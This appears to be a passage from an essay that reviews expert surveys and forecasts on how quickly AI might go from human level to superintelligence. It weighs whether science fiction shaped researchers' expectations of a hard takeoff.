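In 2009 a panel of senior researchers convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported overall skepticism about an intelligence explosion. Thorstad quotes the panel's complaint about a tendency "to dwell on radical long-term outcomes of AI research", which the panel's summary attributed to the general public, science fiction writers and futurists. This fits the hypothesis that fiction pushed experts away from sudden scenarios, though the panelists may simply have found the arguments weak. The panel published no vote, so it is unclear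 how many members were skeptical or how strongly.

Müller and Bostrom asked about speed directly in 2012 and 2013. They invited about 550 people from four groups and got 170 responses. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They asked respondents to assume that such a machine would exist one day, and to estimate the chance that within two years of its arrival, and within 30 years, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions".

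| Group | Responses | Within 2 years (median) | Within 30 years (median) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
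| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

A hard takeoff lasts hours to months, well within the two-year limit, so the typical respondent gave it at most a 10% chance. Even participants in the conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, mostly expected a slower takeoff. Their two medians imply that the chance of superintelligence reaches 50% between 7 and 15 years after human-level AI, depending on how one draws the curve between them. For the most cited authors, it reaches 50% after 30 years.

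The overall figures are weighted toward participants in the AGI conferences, who supplied 42% of the responses. Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organized those conferences and put their names on the invitation, which probably helps explain why 65% of the participants answered, compared with only 10% of the Greek association. They avoided the word "singularity" in the questionnaire so that respondents wouldn't associate it with a particular group.

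### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has put similar questions to much larger samples. For the first survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports two repeats of the survey, to which 738 people responded in 2022 (17% of those contacted) and 2,778 in 2023 (15%).

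These surveys measure from a later starting point than Müller and Bostrom did. They define high-level machine intelligence as achieved when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...", while Müller and Bostrom required only that machines carry out most professions as well as a typical person. The table gives the median answers.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
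| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that AI is vastly better than humans at everything within 2 years of high-level machine intelligence | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that global technological progress becomes dramatically faster within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that the feedback argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct | About even | About even | About even |
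| Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance of arriving | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

By the same rough method as before, the 2023 medians imply a 50% chance of vastly superhuman AI about 17 to 24 years after high-level machine intelligence, which is a soft takeoff. But individual answers varied widely. In 2016 the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 25% on the two-year question, so about a quarter of all respondents gave at least a 25% chance of a takeoff that fast.

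Responses to the question about the feedback argument seem to show much more support for an intelligence explosion. Under this argument, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up further improvements, and in less than five years this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". The median researcher thought the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct.

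Much of the apparent conflict comes from the time limit. If the chance of dramatically faster progress is 20% after two years and 80% after thirty, it should be roughly 26% to 40% after five. The five-year answer was still somewhat higher, perhaps because the question included the premise that AI does the research and a reason to expect acceleration. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion overall but considered it a substantial possibility.

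In 2023 only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Most of the others were probably estimating the speed of a takeoff for the first time, in a survey that took a median of 16 minutes. The typical respondent did not expect a sudden takeoff, even though people facing an unfamiliar question might rely on the first picture that comes to mind, which for many of them would be from a film.

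### Why arrival dates don't measure takeoff

Most published forecasts about advanced AI estimate when it will arrive. Takeoff speed is a separate question about how long it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Someone could expect human-level AI as early as 2030 but a slow takeoff, with superintelligence arriving in 2060. Someone else could expect a hard takeoff in 2090, with human-level AI in January and superintelligence in March.

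In the AI Impacts surveys, the median arrival date moved 13 years closer between the summer of 2022 and the fall of 2023, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. But the median answers about takeoff speed, measured by what would happen in the two years after arrival, did not change.

The link between expected dates and expected takeoff speed may also fail to hold across regions. In 2016, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those from North America expected it in 74. The gap was smaller in 2023 but still there. If researchers who expected earlier dates also expected faster takeoffs, those from Asia should be the strongest believers in an intelligence explosion. But a professor from China interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger,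 2026) said that people there generally don't think one is possible. That is one person's impression, and AI Impacts doesn't break down answers to its speed questions by region.

Subtracting one forecast date from another doesn't give a reliable estimate of takeoff speed. AI Impacts asked some people when machines would outperform humans at every task and others when machines could fully automate every occupation. Those two events should be nearly the same, but in 2023 the answers were 2047 and 2116. In 2016, North Americans put the automation of AI researchers' work about 124 years away, half a century after their date for machines that could do every task better than people. Someone who gives both answers hasn't pictured AI taking over its own development, which is the first step in most arguments for a fast takeoff.

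Smaller changes in wording also affect the answers. When AI Impacts asked people in 2023 for the year by which high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving, the answers implied a date 17 years away. When it fixed the years and asked for probabilities, the answers implied a date 34 years away. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on whether the question included examples of unlikely events.

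### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the largest current source of expert forecasts. It regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records on general forecasting questions). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of the forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

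The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best match for what had happened. In that scenario, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks. In an early result, the institute reported the average estimate, 23%, as the chance the average expert gave to rapid progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), a forum post, pointed out that the panelists had not been estimating that chance.

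The share of panelists expected to pick a scenario isn't the same as the probability that the scenario will happen. A panelist would answer 23% if they were certain that 23% of the panel would pick the rapid scenario and most would pick something slower, but also if they saw a 23% chance that everyone would pick it and a 77% chance that nobody would. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised both the report and the announcement. Even a true probability would have been about how far AI gets by 2030, not how long it takes to go from human level to far beyond it.

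The panel's fourth survey, in late 2025, came closer to the subject of takeoff speed. Its designers wanted forecasts about how AI-driven research might cause an explosion of capabilities, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The published highlights cover coding scores, hiring, company valuations and data centers. Each might hint at a takeoff, but none is an estimate of how long one would take.

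The eighth survey, in April and May 2026, again covered arrival dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050. The group behind *AI 2027* now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The milestones aren't identical, but their different definitions don't easily explain a gap this large. The gap doesn't show whether the two groups disagree about what happens after those milestones.

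### Asking about automated research

The closest recent attempt to measure expected takeoff speed is a pilot that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, reported in METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025). Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

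METR measured the advance in "effective compute", which counts gains from both computing power and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power and its algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold.

The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Both groups also gave forecasts assuming that AI would outdo human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians were then 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters, so much of the original gap seems to have come from disagreement about whether AI would get that good in time. When both groups assumed that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

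The pilot had so few participants that one or two different people could have changed these medians noticeably, and METR warns that the experts weren't representative of the field. A threefold acceleration would fit ten years of progress into three years and four months, which is much slower than a hard takeoff. Fitting ten years into one month would require a 120-fold acceleration, and nobody in the pilot had to estimate the chance of that.

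Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, the most common being about limits on computing power. One researcher at a leading company rejected the "all or nothing view" in which somebody one day gets self-improvement working, and expected the change to be much more gradual.

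These numbers can't be generalized to all AI experts. Field and colleagues looked for people who had published on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, approached others through relevant workshops, and found ten through professional contacts and recommendations. The order of the questions may also have affected the answers, because the interviewer brought up a fast example of an intelligence explosion before asking about one. The interviewer first asked whether participants had read *AI 2027*, and gave those who didn't know it a short description of AI going from roughly human level to superintelligence within a year.

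Senior researchers have clearly become more willing to discuss the subject. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Eric Horvitz, who co-chaired the skeptical panel of 2009. Because researchers can take a possibility seriously without expecting it, this is evidence more about what they consider respectable than about what they predict.

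### Same films, different expectations

Most AI researchers have seen much the same famous films as the people who write about takeoff. If seeing those films were enough to make an expert believe in a hard takeoff, the two groups should have similar expectations.

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, AGI conference participants gave three times the probability that the most cited AI authors did to superintelligence arriving within two years of human-level AI. They also gave a much higher probability to it arriving within 30 years. Vinge and Yudkowsky expected a much faster takeoff than either group, with estimates ranging from hours to at most a year. Exposure to popular films therefore can't explain these differences by itself.

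The comparison is imperfect because the most cited authors were older than the average academic. A researcher who was 60 in 2013 was already over 30 when *The Terminator* came out, and may have grown up with *Forbidden Planet* instead. The AI Impacts samples are a useful check. In 2016 the median respondent had been in the field for only six years, so most of them probably grew up after *The Terminator* was released. Their median answer to the two-year question was 10%, which hardly suggests that researchers who grew up with the film expect machines to leap ahead suddenly.

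Field and colleagues also compared current researchers at leading AI companies with academics. The two groups have similar training, and many of the company researchers came from academia. Yet the company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles and were more skeptical of explosive growth. The interviews suggest several causes unrelated to films. Company researchers had watched progress from the inside and seen earlier objections fail. Their employers also encouraged discussion of these topics and had commercial reasons to make ambitious claims.

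Selection is another explanation. Some participants said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for AI companies, which can produce a large difference between groups without changing anyone's mind. For example, if 100 out of 1,000 researchers expect a hard takeoff, and 45% of them join a community that only 5% of the other researchers join, the community gets 45 believers and 45 others. Half its members then expect a hard takeoff, compared with a tenth of the original population.

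*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median estimate before the Harvard talk on AI risk was 50%, ten times the 5% that 1,321 AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. The questions weren't identical and AI had advanced in the meantime, but much of the gap probably reflects who chose to attend.

Selection doesn't rule out an influence from fiction, because stories could affect who joins a community. Some of the researchers Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard interviewed said that fiction had helped draw them into AI. If novels attract people who already find sudden change plausible, they could raise the share of a community that expects a sudden takeoff without changing any individual's expectations. The critics make a stronger claim, that the stories gave people the belief.

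The comparison also rules out films as an explanation much better than it rules out books. Almost everyone has heard of Skynet, but few machine learning researchers have read *A Fire Upon the Deep*, while many of the people who argued about takeoff in the 1990s had. A critic could reasonably say that the two groups never shared exposure to the relevant fiction.

Testing that would require a survey that recorded both what respondents had read or watched and how long they expected a takeoff to last. No survey described here recorded both. AI Impacts collected information on respondents' education, careers and citations, and on how much they had thought about the subject. Müller and Bostrom asked about expertise. Field and colleagues came closest by asking about *AI 2027*, but they don't report how many participants had read it or whether those readers expected a faster takeoff. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard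 asked about reading but not about takeoff.

The missing questions would be easy to add. AI Impacts already gives different versions of its questions to random groups, so it could also vary the question order, as Carpenter and Young did in their survey on autonomous weapons. With the list of titles, it could check whether heavy readers of Vinge answer differently from their colleagues. Those readers might still differ for other reasons, but the comparison would be far better than guessing from age.

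The interviews contain some evidence that the subject's reputation discourages academics from discussing it. One doctoral student said that anyone who brings up intelligence explosions at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another researcher thought academics might fear for their funding. Anonymous surveys should reduce the problem if academics are hiding their views for these reasons, but people who avoid discussing a subject may also never think it through.

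### The public, superforecasters and the record so far

In the panel's eighth survey, members of the public expected slower AI progress than the experts did. The public expected AI to reach 80% success in 2037 on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. If films set people's expectations, the public would also predict rapid progress, because they have seen the same films and have less technical knowledge to correct them with.

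The public was also less likely to expect AI to rank among history's most important technologies by 2040. Experts and superforecasters gave almost identical answers to that question. Superforecasters are mostly generalists whose reputations depend on accurate forecasts about subjects such as elections and oil prices, so it is hard to attribute the experts' views to the culture of AI research.

Recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. In the panel's fourth survey, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The problem set changes over time and the model solved only five of 15 problems, so luck may have helped.

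The Forecasting Research Institute had already reported the same pattern in a September 2025 paper. Both subject experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI's progress on three benchmarks, which tested competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects and comprehension of long texts.

In the eighth survey, the panel also forecast the length of software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. AI had already passed the public's year-end forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months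 left.

AI experts underestimated the pace of progress on these questions, which counts against the idea that science fiction has given them an exaggerated sense of speed. It also weakens the case for deferring to the skeptical majority in older surveys. But these forecasts were about progress toward advanced AI, not takeoff. Forecasters who underestimated test scores may still be right that going from human-level AI to far more capable AI will take 20 years.
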